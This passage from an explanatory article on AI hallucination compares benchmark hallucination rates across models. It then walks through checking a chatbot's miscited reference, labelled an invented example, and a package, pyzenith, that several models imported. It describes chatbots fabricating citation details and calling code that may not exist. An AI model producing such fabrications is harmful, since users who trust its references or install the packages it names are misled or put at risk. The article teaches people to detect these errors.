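The benchmark's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, not how often its answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) divides the wrong answers by the wrong answers plus the abstentions, which would give Fable 5.1 about 69%. In *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, karozieminski reports rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, and concludes that GPT-5.5 is the worst of the three for citations. But the benchmark tests factual recall and doesn't ask for references, so it is weak evidence for that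 conclusion.

These differences suggest that developers can make models more willing to abstain, but they don't isolate the effect of training, because a model's index also rises if it knows more. None of these figures counts fabrications separately from other errors.

### Checking one reference and one package

In this invented example, a chatbot cites a real article, listed in the middle column, to support the claim "Chatbots wrote 4,046 false citations in medical papers."

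| Detail | Chatbot's reference | Published record |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Topaz, Walters and Wilder | Topaz, Roguin, Gupta, Zhang and Peltonen |
| Title | Fabricated citations: An audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers | The same |
| Journal | Nature Medicine | The Lancet |
| Year | 2026 | 2026 |

1. Open the DOI. In this example it leads to the article in *The Lancet*, so a check that stops here would pass the reference.
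2. Compare each detail. The authors and the journal are wrong. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if at least two key details match no reliable source, and this one would qualify. The article itself exists, though, so the user can correct the reference.
3. Read the article to see whether it supports the claim. The audit did find 4,046 fabricated citations, but it doesn't show that chatbots wrote them all. Paper mills, which sell fake research, and deliberate manipulation are other possible causes. The user has to change the claim as well as the reference.

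In one request, Hillah and colleagues asked for clustering (sorting data into groups) with a package called pyzenith. All six models wrote code that imports it.

1. Look up the exact name. PyPI has a package called pyzenith, so the name passes.
2. Read the description. The package presents itself as a framework for optimising machine-learning models, which is a different job from clustering. The chatbot may have invented the functions it calls.
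3. Look at its history. Somebody first published it in December 2025, and the author field was empty when the researchers checked in May 2026. Many legitimate new packages look like this, so it is only a reason to look more closely.
4. Search a malware database. The researchers found no entry for pyzenith, which means only that nobody had reported it there.

Nothing here suggests that pyzenith is harmful, but the programmer has no reason to install it for this task. They can use an established package such as scikit-learn and check the chatbot's next attempt against the clustering functions listed in the package's documentation.
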